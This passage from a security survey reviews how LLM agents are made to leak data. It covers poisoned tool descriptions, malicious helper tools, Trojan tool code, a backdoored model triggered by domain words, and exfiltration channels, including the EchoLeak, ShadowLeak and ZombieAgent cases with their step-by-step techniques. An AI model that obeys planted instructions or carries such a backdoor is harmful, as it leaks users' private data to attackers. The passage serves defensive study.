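Zhang and colleagues also found that a model can resist instructions in tool results but follow them in tool descriptions, or the reverse. In both places, the instructions were made to look as if they came from the user. GPT-5 followed 0.3% of those in results and 48.9% of those in descriptions, while GPT-4o-mini followed 91.8% of those in results and 2.6% of those in descriptions. The wording differed between the two attacks, so position may not explain the whole gap. Still, a low success rate for planted emails does not show that a model will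 resist poisoned descriptions.

Liu and colleagues report much higher success rates, from about 72% for Qwen3 32B to nearly 100% for GPT-4o. After each run, scripts collected evidence from an isolated test machine, and people checked it. What counts as success varies by case. In some cases the agent has to upload a file or send an email, while in others an unauthorised read or deletion is enough. The category called sensitive information leakage also includes cases of reading data, so its rate may include runs in which the attacker received nothing.

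The exact figures also don't fit the reported number of runs. A rate that rounds to 98% requires at least 40 runs, and five of the six categories contain such a rate, which implies at least 200 runs per model. Liu and colleagues report 160. The published rates may include adjustment or averaging that the study does not explain. They are still good evidence that most of these agents often obeyed poisoned descriptions, but small differences between models mean little.

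Attacks that changed the description of a familiar tool succeeded 95.2% of the time on average, compared with 82.8% for attacks that introduced a new malicious tool. Liu and colleagues suggest that models trust familiar tools more. If so, a tool that changes after approval is especially dangerous. But the instructions in one set of attacks may also have been more persuasive, and a fair test would use the same instruction in both kinds of tool.

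Some DeepSeek and Claude agents in this study noticed the damage after carrying out the instruction and tried to undo it, for example by restoring a deleted file. This helps when data has been changed or deleted, but an agent cannot take back a password that an attacker has already received.

### Newer models and tools that appear on a web page

The attacker in the WebMCP study controls a script, such as one from an advertising company, on a web page that the agent is using. The user has not installed a malicious server. The script adds or replaces tools while the agent works on tasks such as sending a sales report or paying for an online order. Lee and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They count a run as a success only if the agent calls the malicious tool and the data reaches the attacker's address, so this is the clearest measure of leakage among these comparisons.

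When the script registered a malicious tool under a trusted tool's name before the real one could load, the attack succeeded every time. The model had no trusted version to choose, so better judgement about descriptions could not have helped. Only 17% of tasks finished, but Lee and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of their malicious tool. A more careful attacker could return plausible results and let the task continue.

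When the trusted tools stayed in place and the malicious tool's description presented it as a required step, the attack succeeded 78% of the time against GPT-5.4, 38% against Claude Opus 4.6 and 62% against Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents still completed 81% of their tasks. In a separate test, the attack succeeded 82% of the time on average when the tool appeared before the agent had read anything sensitive, and 28% when it appeared just before the agent's final action.

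The model never called a tool with a neutral name and description. When the tool had a plausible business name and a mild warning about skipping it, the attack succeeded 39% of the time. The effect of tagging a tool as read-only is less clear, since attacks using the tag succeeded 87% of the time in one test and 6% in another. In the first test, the tool was called `audit_logger` and the harmless tool used for comparison had a different name, so the name may have caused much of the effect attributed to the tag.

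Lee and colleagues also show why calls to a malicious tool should be measured separately from leaks. When they restricted the data that outside tools could receive, the agents still called the malicious tool in most attempts, but no data reached the attacker.

Liu et al. and Zhang et al. both argue that more capable models are more vulnerable because they follow instructions better and use tools more competently. The best evidence is that turning on Qwen3 8B's reasoning mode raised its task completion from 51% to 65% and the average success rate across all 12 kinds of attack from 47% to 57%. But more capable models are not always more vulnerable. In the WebMCP tests, the success rate of attacks using poisoned descriptions rose slightly from 72% for GPT-4o to 78% for GPT-5.4, but fell from 75% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 38% for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude's improvement suggests that a developer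 can make a model more capable without making it more likely to follow malicious descriptions, although more than a third of the attacks on the newer model still delivered data to the attacker.

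## Malicious tools that pose as helpers or hide harmful code

A careful reviewer can find the malicious instruction in a poisoned tool description, but some malicious tools contain no such instruction. Some of these offer a service that another tool seems to need, and the model sends them the user's data as ordinary input. Others do the harm in their code, which the model normally never reads.

### A helper for a news tool

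YahooFinanceNews is a real tool that finds news about a company. Its description asks for the company's ticker, the short code under which its shares trade, such as AAPL for Apple. Li, Cui and colleagues, in *Les Dissonances* (2026), built a malicious helper for it called CompanyToTicker. The helper's description offers to find the ticker of any company mentioned in a query. The attack has five steps:

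1. The user asks her agent for news about Apple.
2. The model reads the tool descriptions and finds that the news tool needs a ticker and that CompanyToTicker supplies one.
3. The model calls CompanyToTicker with the company's name or, because the description asks for a query, with the user's whole question.
4. The helper's code sends this text to the attacker's server and returns the correct ticker.
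5. The model calls the news tool with the ticker, and the user gets her news.

If she mentioned that she was thinking of selling her shares, the attacker may now know that too. The helper worked as described, and a reviewer would see nothing odd in its description.

GPT-4o-mini could supply the tickers and use the news tool correctly without the helper, but it tended to call the helper when one was available. Li and colleagues explain that models generally tend to rely on outside information over their own, which may be out of date. In a larger test, though, the agent called a ticker helper only about half the time, because many of the requests already contained the ticker. When the requests named the company instead, it called the helper almost every time.

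### When the agent selects the helper

Li and colleagues state formally what a helper has to achieve. Let S be the agent's context, T* the set of tools it would most probably choose for the task, and t the malicious tool. The attack requires

Pr(T* ∪ {t} | S) ≥ Pr(T* | S) + ε, with ε > 0.

The agent must be more likely, by some margin, to choose its usual tools with the helper than without it. If it uses the news tool alone for 20% of requests and with the helper for 75%, the helper meets the condition with a margin of 0.55.

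The agent's results with the helper must also stay close in meaning to its results without it. The user then has no reason to suspect anything, and a filter that looks for out-of-place text has nothing to find. Theft meets this condition more easily than falsifying data, the other use Li and colleagues tested. One of their helpers, described as a tool for validating financial figures, raised the share prices in the data by 10%, so the answer stayed on topic but was wrong.

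They call the need that a helper exploits a *hook*, and they found several kinds:

| Hook | What the helper offers | Tools it can attach to |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | A ticker, an airport code or a database identifier | Financial news, flight search, WikiData |
| An unusual input format | A correctly arranged list | YouTube search |
| A common input format | A check that a web address or a piece of structured data is valid | Any tool that takes such input |
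| A recurring situation | An explanation of an error, or a security check | Whatever the agent is using at the time |

Malicious tools that pose as security checks can collect data especially easily. A tool described as detecting attempts to manipulate the model needs the user's request as input, so the agent sends it the request at the start of a task. A tool described as checking database commands for vulnerabilities receives each command before the agent runs it. Honest companies offer tools that detect manipulation, so a malicious one would not seem strange in a list of tools.

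When a malicious tool offers the same service as an honest one, the wording of their descriptions can determine which one the model calls. Li and colleagues automated the search for wording that models prefer. Their program compares descriptions in pairs, keeps the ones a model chooses most often, and has another model rewrite them to stress qualities such as efficiency. In one test, Qwen 2.5 chose a malicious search tool described as optimised for quick answers over Google Search for all 30 queries. Results for other pairs varied widely. GPT-4o-mini never chose the rewritten tool over one called You Search. In many pairings, Llama 3.1 chose the rewritten tool about half the time, mainly because it tends to call whichever tool is listed first. The formal condition above does not cover this kind of competition, because the model calls the malicious tool in place of the honest one rather than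 alongside it.

### Requests for additional data

When an agent calls a malicious helper tool, the attacker receives whatever the model puts in the arguments. The attacker can therefore design the tool to request more data than the task needs, as long as the request seems reasonable.

Suppose a user asks for the airport nearest to Cali in Colombia. The airport tool needs only the city. Li and colleagues added a helper called LocationValidator, which offers to format the city correctly and to warn the user if it does not match her current location. The warning sounds useful because people sometimes book flights from the wrong one of two cities with the same name. But the comparison requires her address, so the model gives it to the attacker's tool if it appears anywhere in the context or in the stored history of her tasks.

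The helper can request the address in its main description, in the definition of an argument, or by naming an argument "current user location", in which case the description need not mention the address. A tool can also fetch its description from the author's server when the agent starts, so the model may never see the harmless description that a reviewer approved. LangChain supports this feature, which has a legitimate use: developers can create related tools from one piece of code.

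A helper that the agent calls after the victim tool can also require that tool's output as input, such as the text of a document, on the pretext of checking it. Li and colleagues call the theft of data that other tools handle *cross-tool harvesting*. It relies on the agent's habit of sending a tool more data than it needs, as in the calls to the clinic's payment tool, but here the data goes to an attacker who designed the input field to collect private details.

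### Chord's tests of 66 tools

Li and colleagues built a test system called Chord to find out how many real tools offer such hooks. For each target tool, Chord uses GPT-4o to write typical requests. It also has GPT-4o write two malicious helpers, one to run before the target and one after. A fresh agent then handles five different requests with each helper available. If the agent calls the helper in fewer than three of the five, Chord can rewrite the helper's description and test it again.

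When the agent calls the helper, a second part of Chord lists data that the target handles, such as an address or a search query. For each item, it gives the helper an argument that calls for that data, runs five more requests, and records whether the helper receives the data. A third part tests whether the helper can falsify the target's input or output.

Li and colleagues collected 281 tools from LangChain and a similar library, Llama-Index, between October 2024 and March 2025. They excluded tools that needed a paid account or a complicated setup, which left 66 they could run.

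| | LangChain | Llama-Index | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested | 37 | 29 | 66 |
| Agent called the helper | 27 | 23 | 50 (76%) |
| Helper received the requested data | 27 | 21 | 48 (73%) |
| Helper falsified data | 22 | 23 | 45 (68%) |

The percentages are shares of all 66 tools. The study's introduction instead describes the 72% harvesting figure as a share of the hijacked tools, but harvesting worked for 48 of those 50 tools, or 96%. When the agent called a helper, it almost always passed along at least some of the requested data.

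A tool counts as vulnerable if the attack worked in at least one of five rounds, with the helper placed either before or after it. This standard is lenient, because a helper that worked 20% of the time in each position would have about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten independent rounds. But when the helper came before the target, the agent called it at a median rate of 100% in both libraries, and the median harvesting rate was 100% for LangChain and 80% for Llama-Index. Helpers placed after the target harvested data less reliably, with medians of 30% for LangChain and 60% for Llama-Index.

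Some of the harvested data was private, such as physical addresses, medical searches and the contents of documents. Other items, such as a public company's name or a weather report, would harm few people if leaked. The totals count both, so 73% is not the share of tools from which an attacker could take something confidential.

Every test also began with the malicious helper already among the agent's tools. The 76% therefore measures the share of tools an attacker could build a helper for, not how many agents have one installed. A "vulnerable" tool may not contain a fault. The news tool's developer could remove one reason for an agent to call a malicious helper by accepting company names as well as tickers, but the agent could still call a helper that offers to explain errors.

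Rates were lower with other models. Li and colleagues took the helpers that Chord had made for LangChain tools and gave them to three models:

| Model | Helper called before the target | Helper called after the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 42.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 57.9% | 21.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 25.9% | 13.5% |

Llama 4 Scout often called the helper and the target at the same time or produced invalid calls, so its low rate partly reflects poor tool use. GPT-4o wrote the helpers, so they may have suited it better than the other models. All three models are now old. The closest evidence on newer models comes from the WebMCP tests in the previous section, where mildly worded descriptions also worked in some runs. Several protections that Li and colleagues added to their agents made little difference, as the section on training and screening explains.

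### How malicious tools reach users

Developers often install tools in bundles. LangChain's documentation recommends importing a whole toolkit instead of single tools, so that the agent can choose the most suitable tool and keep working if one fails. Its Gmail toolkit, for example, contains five tools. A developer who follows this advice may not read every tool's description, and an attacker can hide one malicious tool among several useful ones.

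Volunteers contribute many of these tools, and Li and colleagues found that the review guidelines at LangChain and Llama-Index were not designed to catch security threats. Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models and tools, let developers publish a tool without review. Some directories only link to tools on GitHub, where the author can change the code at any time.

There are now so many tools that reviewing them all by hand would be difficult. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports that mcp.so, a directory of MCP servers, listed more than 20,000 tools about a year after it opened. Another directory, skillsmp, listed over 934,000 within months.

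### What a tool's code can reach

A tool that poses as a helper obtains data by getting the model to send it. Harmful code hidden in a tool may be able to take data without the model if the tool runs on the user's own computer. Many users install tools this way, which gives the code the same access to the machine as the agent. If the tool runs on its author's server, the author cannot read the user's files directly and receives only what the model sends.

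| Data | Code on the user's computer | Code on the author's server |
|---|---|---|
| The user's current request | Only if the model passes it | Only if the model passes it |
| Results from other tools in this task | Only if the model passes them | Only if the model passes them |
| Memory saved from earlier tasks | Directly, if the agent keeps it in files | Only if the model passes it |
| The agent's collection of reference documents | Directly, if they are on the machine | Only if the model passes them |
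| Passwords and access keys in a settings file | Directly | Only if the model passes them |

The middle column follows the account by Hu, Jia and colleagues, who assume that nothing on the computer confines the tool to its own files.

A cautious model protects only the data that passes through it. It may refuse to put a password into an argument, but the tool's code can read the same password from the settings file and send it out over its own connection. The password would not appear in any message or tool call in the transcript, so a tester who searches the transcript for a secret string, as in the experiments described earlier, would record no leak.

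### MalTool's malicious code

Hu, Jia and colleagues sorted 13 kinds of harmful behaviour by what they damage. Five affect confidentiality:

- sending the tool's arguments to the attacker
- saving the arguments in a local file for later theft
- sending local files to the attacker
- searching for stored passwords and keys
- using stolen keys to make requests to other services

Four acts damage integrity, for example by deleting files or planting false records in the agent's memory, and four make the agent slow or unusable, for example by encrypting its files. Most of the acts are familiar from older malware, but the agent's memory and reference documents are newer targets. The code runs because a model chose the tool, so it doesn't need to exploit a flaw in the operating system.

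The researchers then used language models to write tools with each behaviour. A separate program, the verifier, ran every tool in a controlled environment and checked its effects. To test a tool meant to steal files, the verifier created a file with known contents and accepted the tool only if all of those contents reached a test server.

The verifier also rejected near-copies, since a scanner that recognised one could recognise them all. It broke each program into structural pieces, such as a condition together with the code that depends on it, and ignored the names of variables. If A_s and B_s are the numbers of times piece s occurs in programs A and B, their similarity is

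J(A, B) = Σ min(A_s, B_s) / Σ max(A_s, B_s),

where both sums run over all the pieces. Suppose A contains one piece three times and another once, while B contains those pieces twice and once, plus a third piece that A lacks. The similarity is (2 + 1 + 0)/(3 + 1 + 1) = 0.6. The verifier accepted programs up to 0.7, so B would pass.

Every tool in the final collection worked, largely because failed ones were discarded, so the number of attempts is a better measure of difficulty. Three models with weakened safety training needed between 1.1 and 6.8 attempts on average for each accepted tool, depending on the model and the behaviour. Safety training did not prevent the attack, as GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro also produced tools with all 13 behaviours, at average costs of 1.7, 3.3 and 1.6 cents per tool respectively. Much of the code is probably hard to distinguish from that of legitimate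 programs, which also upload files and delete records.

The collection contains 1,300 standalone tools, 100 for each behaviour. The researchers also made 5,727 Trojan tools by inserting the harmful code into real tools from three public directories. The Trojan tools that steal arguments take the ones the original tool already receives, so they need no suspicious extra field. The researchers ran 130 of the Trojan tools by hand, and all of them provided the advertised service while carrying out the harmful act.

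### How well scanners found it

Hu, Jia and colleagues ran six scanners on the tools and also counted how many tools at least one scanner flagged. They tested for false alarms on 1,147 repositories containing 4,846 real tools presumed to be harmless. The table gives the share of Trojan tools missed for the five behaviours that affect confidentiality. Its last row combines the false alarms that the study lists by category.

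| | VirusTotal | Cisco MCP Scanner | Any of the six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed: sends arguments out | 100% | 13.6% | 9.3% |
| Missed: saves arguments locally | 100% | 9.5% | 4.3% |
| Missed: sends files out | 99% | 20.0% | 7.5% |
| Missed: searches for keys | 100% | 90.0% | 4.3% |
| Missed: uses stolen keys | 100% | 52.2% | 5.0% |
| Harmless repositories flagged | 0% | 0.6% | 66% |

VirusTotal, which combines many commercial antivirus programs, found almost nothing. All six scanners together caught most of the Trojan tools but also flagged about two thirds of the harmless repositories. Two of the researchers inspected 200 flagged tools from the harmless set and found no explicit malicious behaviour, so most of these alarms are probably false.

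False alarms matter more when malicious tools are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 repositories contain a tool that sends its arguments to an attacker. The six scanners together would find about 91 of them but also flag about 6,500 harmless repositories, so only 1.4% of the alarms would be genuine. The Cisco scanner alone would find about 86 and flag about 60 harmless repositories, so 59% of its alarms would be genuine, and a directory could check them all by hand.

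The researchers conclude that existing scanners have limited effectiveness, but the Cisco scanner detects code that sends data directly to an attacker better than this suggests. Its poor result on tools that search for keys is hard to interpret, because the test required the tool only to read the settings file, and a legitimate tool may read the same file to log in to a service.

The results may still overstate how well scanners would do against a determined attacker. A single model, GPT-OSS-20B, wrote all the harmful code in the Trojan tools, and nobody adapted the code to avoid a particular scanner. An attacker can run a publicly available scanner on a tool before releasing it and keep changing the code until the scanner no longer flags it. Hu, Jia and colleagues suggest that scanners compare a tool's description with its code, since a mismatch is harder to explain away than a suspicious-looking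 line of code.

### The postmark-mcp package

In September 2025 the security firm Koi reported what it called the first malicious MCP server found in real use. Postmark, a company that delivers email for other businesses, had an official MCP server on GitHub. The Hacker News (2025) reports that a developer copied it and published the copy under the same name, postmark-mcp, on npm, a public registry from which programmers install software. Postmark stated in its *Security Alert* that it had nothing to do with the package and had not published its server on npm.

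The server's first fifteen versions did only what was advertised, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, added one line of code that blind-copied every email to the developer's own address. According to Koi, the copied emails included password resets, invoices and confidential documents.

The tool's code caused this theft without the model's involvement, by adding an extra recipient after it received the call. The whole message leaked even when the agent left out unnecessary detail and addressed it to the right person. A user who inspected the arguments before approving the call would have seen only the intended recipient. The same line of code in an ordinary email library would have done the same damage without a language model. An agent increases the risk mainly because it can write and send mail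 from several connected services without a person handling each message.

A review at installation would also have failed for anyone who installed an earlier version, because that version did not yet contain the harmful line. The developer's background gave no warning either. Koi describes him as a software engineer who used his real name and had many legitimate projects on GitHub.

The number of victims is unknown. Koi reports 1,500 downloads a week and estimates that hundreds of developers had built the server into their work. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* counts just over 1,643 downloads in total before the package disappeared. Downloads include repeated and automatic installations, and some people will have downloaded only a harmless version.

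The Hacker News reports that the developer has since deleted the package from npm, but that does not remove it from computers where it is already installed.

### A compromised model with honest tools

The model itself can also be malicious, even if every tool is harmless. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) tested this with a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that is trained into a model and activated only by certain inputs. The attacker further trains a freely available model as an assistant for a particular field and publishes it. A user then downloads it and runs it on her own machine, perhaps to keep her data private.

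The trigger is a combination of one to five words that people in that field commonly use. For live streamers, it might be "OBS" and "Twitch", a recording program and a streaming site. For Alzheimer's caregivers, it might be "donepezil", a drug for the disease. The words can appear anywhere in the request, so the victim activates the backdoor by asking a normal question.

The attack requires the agent to have one tool that reads its stored memory, which may hold the user's name, location, contact details and past conversations, and another that can make web requests to any address. When the trigger appears, the model reads the memory, encodes what it finds and sends it to the attacker's server in a web request that looks like a search of technical documentation. The model also answers the user's question, so the user sees a normal reply.

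Zhang and Pei trained three models, with 7, 12 and 20 billion parameters, and tested each configuration on 1,000 requests that contained the trigger. The backdoor activated in 94.3% to 98.8% of them. It counted as activated if the model read the memory and then made a request to the attacker's server, so the figure does not measure how much private data that request contained. The tests used invented users in an isolated environment. The models' scores on a standard test of conversation fell by less than 1%, too little for a user to notice.

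The backdoor activated by mistake on 0.1% to 1.2% of 5,000 general requests. This low rate helps the attacker because someone testing the model with everyday questions will rarely set it off, while a livestreamer may mention OBS and Twitch every day. Even at 0.1%, though, the agent would contact an unfamiliar server 5 times in 5,000 requests. A tester could notice this by recording the agent's outgoing traffic, but probably not by reading only its answers.

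The attacker's server can also return text that leads the model to ask the user for more details. Zhang and Pei estimated the effect without running whole conversations. They assumed that each successful turn reveals two new items from a profile of ten, and calculated that a fully cooperative user would reveal about 7.8 items in five turns. The estimate falls to 2.6 if there is only a 50% chance at each turn that the user continues and the trigger persists. They describe the higher figure as an upper bound, but the formula printed beside it gives at most about 6.5 items with the success rates they measured. The calculation therefore supports only the general point that a longer conversation gives the attacker more chances.

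Zhang and Pei tried two filters that examine the text an agent retrieves from the web. Neither could stop the initial theft, because the agent sends the private data in its request, before the filters have a reply to examine.

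## The channels through which data leaves the system

An attacker who has redirected an agent gets data only when the agent does something the attacker can observe. Exit channels differ in what the attacker sees, which affects how much data a single action can leak and which restrictions would stop the leak.

| What the attacker observes | Example | What one use can carry |
|---|---|---|
| A message sent to them | An email containing a contract | The whole text |
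| Arguments that their own tool receives | A call to a logging tool | Whatever fits in the arguments |
| A web address requested from their server | The agent opens a page whose address includes a customer's name | Whatever fits in an address |
| An image requested when the answer appears | The user's browser loads a picture whose address includes the name | Whatever fits in an address |
| A public post or shared file | A pull request on a public repository | The whole text |
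| Only whether requests occur, or in what order | The agent opens some of the attacker's fixed pages | A few bits per request |

Web addresses can carry data because the part after the site's name can contain almost any text, and websites commonly log the addresses people request. OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links* gives a harmless example. A user asks where to buy a car, and ChatGPT, which has information that she lives in London, offers a link that ends in "London". If she clicks it, the car site receives her city.

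An image can leak data without a click because the browser requests it as soon as the answer appears. *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* (Willison, 2024) explains that Slack and Discord fetch any link posted in a chat to show a preview, so a chatbot that posts a link containing private data can also leak it before anyone clicks. Slack lets chatbot developers turn these previews off. The security firm PromptArmor later found the same problem with agents that people control through messaging apps, including OpenClaw, which was vulnerable by default when used through Telegram.

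### Why a read-only tool can send data

A read-only tool does not change the data at the service it reads, but it has to send a page's address to open the page and a query to run a search. If an attacker runs the server, the attacker receives both, so the read-only label does not limit who can see what the agent asked for.

The risk depends on who operates the service, because the operator receives the search. The operator may be the provider of a company's own file store, or it may be an attacker. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the documentation for an optional security setting in ChatGPT, treats reading from a trusted app as less risky than writing to it, but advises against both with an untrusted app. For write actions, it tells administrators to consider who can see the result. The write in the support-ticket attack described earlier would fail this test, because the customer could read the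 new row even though the agent wrote only to the developer's own database.

### How much a channel can carry

If an attacker can distinguish N different requests, the agent's choice of one reveals at most log₂ N bits. A series of k choices, received in a known order, reveals at most k × log₂ N bits. For example, suppose the attacker's site has 36 fixed pages, one for each letter and digit. Each request then reveals at most log₂ 36 ≈ 5.2 bits, and the agent can leak the safe code 1492 by opening the pages for 1, 4, 9 and 2 in that order.

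The table compares this with other channels. Its figures are for an attacker who uses the most efficient code possible. With 36 pages, such an attacker needs only three requests to send a four-digit number, because three requests can encode 36³ = 46,656 values and there are 10,000 four-digit numbers.

| What the agent can do | Bits per choice | Choices needed for a four-digit code | Choices needed for a 128-bit key |
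|---|---|---|---|
| Write 100 characters into an address, each from a set of 64 | 600 | 1 | 1 |
| Open one of 10,000 fixed pages | 13.3 | 1 | 10 |
| Open one of 36 fixed pages | 5.2 | 3 | 25 |
| Open a single fixed page or not | 1 | 14 | 128 |
| Make no request the attacker can observe | 0 | Impossible | Impossible |

Forbidding the model to build new addresses closes the channel in the first row but leaves the next three open. The attacker can prepare the addresses in advance, so none of them contains the secret, but the agent's choice of which to open still depends on it, which violates noninterference. The restriction makes theft slower and easier to notice, and it protects long documents much better than short codes.

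Requests that arrive out of order give the attacker less information. If the attacker learns only that a four-digit code contains the digits 1, 2, 4 and 9, there are still 24 possible codes, so the attacker is missing log₂ 24 ≈ 4.6 of the 13.3 bits. The attacker can avoid this by preparing a separate set of 36 pages for each position in the code, which takes 4 × 36 = 144 pages for four characters.

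However, even a channel that can carry only a short string can leak a large file, because the string can give access to it. Willison describes a Microsoft case from May 2026 in which an agent could send messages containing images from outside websites, so opening a message could transmit data to an attacker. Microsoft's file service, OneDrive, can create download links that work without a login, so transmitting one such link would be enough to steal a file of any size.

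### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their organisation's mail, files and chats. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how Aim Labs, a security company's research department, extracted data from Copilot. The attack could reach anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and documents retrieved for the user.

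A stranger sent an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot, worded as if they were for the employee so that Microsoft's filter would not recognise them as a prompt injection. The email covered several common workplace topics. When the employee later asked about one of them, Copilot retrieved the email and followed the instructions, and its answer included an image whose address contained private data.

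Microsoft had two safeguards against this kind of leak. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, but missed links written in a less common format. The web page also let the browser load images only from approved sites, most of them Microsoft's. One of these was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any web address passed to it. The browser requested the image from this service, which then sent a request containing the data to the attacker's server.

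According to the case study *EchoLeak* (2025), the flaw of the same name was discovered and reported to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft repaired it without customers having to do anything. Microsoft stated that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, and Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. Ravia does not describe the repair. Microsoft may have been able to check its own records for signs of theft, since stolen data would have passed through its Teams service.

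### ShadowLeak in ChatGPT's research agent

Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that gathers information and writes a report. The security firm connected the agent to a Gmail account and planted instructions in one of the emails. When the user asked for research on her recent mail, the agent read an employee's name and address in another message and sent them to Radware's test server through the tool it used to open web pages.

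Radware needed several attempts to get the agent to open the address. The agent refused plain requests to send personal data, and it searched online for addresses it considered suspicious instead of opening them. Radware made progress by naming the page-opening tool and telling the agent to keep trying. Even then, the agent sometimes left out the personal data. The attack became reliable when the email told the agent to encode the data first, supposedly to keep it secure. Radware believes that the software carrying out the request then received only a harmless-looking string.

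Radware reports a success rate of 100% in repeated tests. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) quotes an email with the same wording and reports that it worked 50% of the time. Radware used several versions of its email, so the two figures may refer to different versions. Either rate is high enough for an attacker who can send more than one message.

Radware reported the attack on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*, after the fix ChatGPT could open a web address only exactly as it had received it, and would not add data to the address even when instructed to. Radware demonstrated the attack with an example mailbox and reports no theft from real users.

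### ZombieAgent and the fixed addresses

Radware's *ZombieAgent* explains how Zvika Babo, one of the researchers behind ShadowLeak, got around this change. The planted email supplied a complete web address for every letter and digit, plus one for a space. ChatGPT found the private data and opened the address for each character in turn. It never modified an address, so it obeyed the new rule. Babo prepared separate addresses for each position so that he could put the characters back in order.

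The data came from Gmail in the main demonstration, but Radware lists Outlook, Google Drive and GitHub as other possible sources, along with the user's past conversations and ChatGPT's stored memories. As with ShadowLeak, the requests were sent from OpenAI's servers. Radware also tried a version that used images in the user's browser, but found it less reliable and easier to block.

An attacker can extract a lot of data through a narrow channel if they can keep using it. OpenAI had tried to prevent lasting attacks by stopping ChatGPT from using its memory after it had used a connected service in the same chat. Babo found that ChatGPT could still use its memory first and a connected service afterward. A file the user shared with ChatGPT could place an instruction in its memory that made it read an email from the attacker and follow it before answering each new message. In another version of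 the attack, ChatGPT sent out addresses from the user's inbox, and the attacker's server emailed the same planted text to those people.

Babo reported ZombieAgent to OpenAI on 26 September 2025. OpenAI fixed it on 16 December, and Radware published its account on 8 January 2026 without describing the fix. Later in January, OpenAI published a stricter rule for opening web addresses but did not connect it to this case.

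Radware describes only demonstrations. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident database, *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026), states that data theft occurred before the fix. Radware's report does not support this, and the summary may misreport the demonstrations as real thefts.

### What an organisation can see

In EchoLeak, the employee's browser sent the image request. Her company could have recorded it, although it would have looked like a request to Microsoft Teams. In ShadowLeak and the main version of ZombieAgent, OpenAI's servers sent the request, and it never crossed the company's network. Radware points out that web gateways, browser policies and monitoring software on employees' computers cannot detect or block it.

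The company may still see that an employee used ChatGPT and that ChatGPT read her mailbox, but both also happen in normal use. To recognise the theft, an investigator would need a record of the web addresses the agent opened, which the provider holds. OpenAI offers some business and education customers records of activity in connected apps, but these could show only which services the agent used, so the investigator would still need the record of web addresses.

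A customer could lose data through ShadowLeak without any sign of it in its own systems, so the lack of known victims is only limited evidence that no data was stolen. A search of OpenAI's records would be much better evidence, but Radware does not mention one.

### Permitted sites and blocked images

A common restriction is an allow-list, which lets the agent or browser contact only approved sites. This blocks direct requests to an attacker's server, but data can still leave if an approved site forwards requests, as the Teams service did in EchoLeak, or if the attacker can receive data through an approved site.

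Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works with a user's files, restricts outgoing web traffic to a list of sites by default. Willison reports that PromptArmor found a way to get files out through Anthropic's API, which was on the list. Data can leak through a site run by a trustworthy company if strangers can have accounts there, because the attacker may have one.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) notes that many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so checking only the first address against a list of approved sites can miss the final destination. A host can fix this by checking every redirect. Making the list long enough to be useful is harder, and OpenAI says a short one would produce so many warnings that people would stop reading them.

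Blocking outside images prevents leaks when an answer is displayed, but not when the agent opens a page itself. The block also has to cover every version of a product. The security researcher Johann Rehberger reported image leaks to OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, as he recounts in *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* (Embrace The Red). Microsoft restricted images in Bing Chat that May. OpenAI added a check in December, but the ChatGPT apps for Mac and iPhone initially lacked it.

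### Opening only public addresses

OpenAI now checks the full web address instead of just the site. A separate program, which has no access to users' conversations, explores the public web and records the addresses it finds. ChatGPT can open a recorded address automatically. If an address hasn't been recorded, ChatGPT looks for another source or warns the user before opening it. An address that existed before the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's private data, so the check blocks the method used in ShadowLeak. It also blocks a list of new addresses like ZombieAgent's, unless the program has already recorded them.

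But an attacker can use pages that are already in the index. Rehberger notes that a larger website or blog probably already has 36 indexed pages, enough for every letter and digit, and that an attacker could also build a code from thousands of addresses. He adds that OpenAI acknowledges this weakness. An address's presence in the index shows that it is public, but the data leaks through the agent's choice of addresses.

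Rehberger suggests preventing the agent from opening the same page twice in a session, or saving the page so that a second visit sends no request. An attacker with only one page per character could then not spell out a code that repeats a digit, such as 1442. The attacker could get around this by making a separate page for each character at each position. A 20-character password would then take 20 × 36 = 720 indexed pages, which is more work but possible on a large site.

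Limiting the number of requests would restrict the total data leaked. Three requests to a site with 36 pages carry at most 15.5 bits, far too few for a 128-bit key but enough for a four-digit code. The limit would also hinder research that needs many pages from one site.

OpenAI calls its wider safeguard Safe Url. When it detects that ChatGPT is about to send information from the conversation to a third party, it either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request. OpenAI also applies it to searches and page visits in Deep Research. Rehberger still worries that developers may forget to use the safeguard in new features, as happened with the earlier check on images.

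### Filters on outgoing data

A filter can inspect outgoing requests for names, passwords or other private data, but an attacker can get around it by encoding the data, as ShadowLeak did in its attack on ChatGPT, or by sending one character at a time, as ZombieAgent did. Each ZombieAgent request would look like an ordinary web address if examined separately. A filter that examined the whole session might detect a long series of visits to an unfamiliar site, but a research agent may also open many pages in a row in normal use.

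Microsoft (2025) uses fixed rules to block known methods of data theft, asks the user for consent, and controls what data the model can reach. Such rules can miss new methods, and EchoLeak got past two rules of this kind. Microsoft advises developers to assume that some prompt injections will succeed and to give agents as few permissions as possible.

### Lockdown Mode

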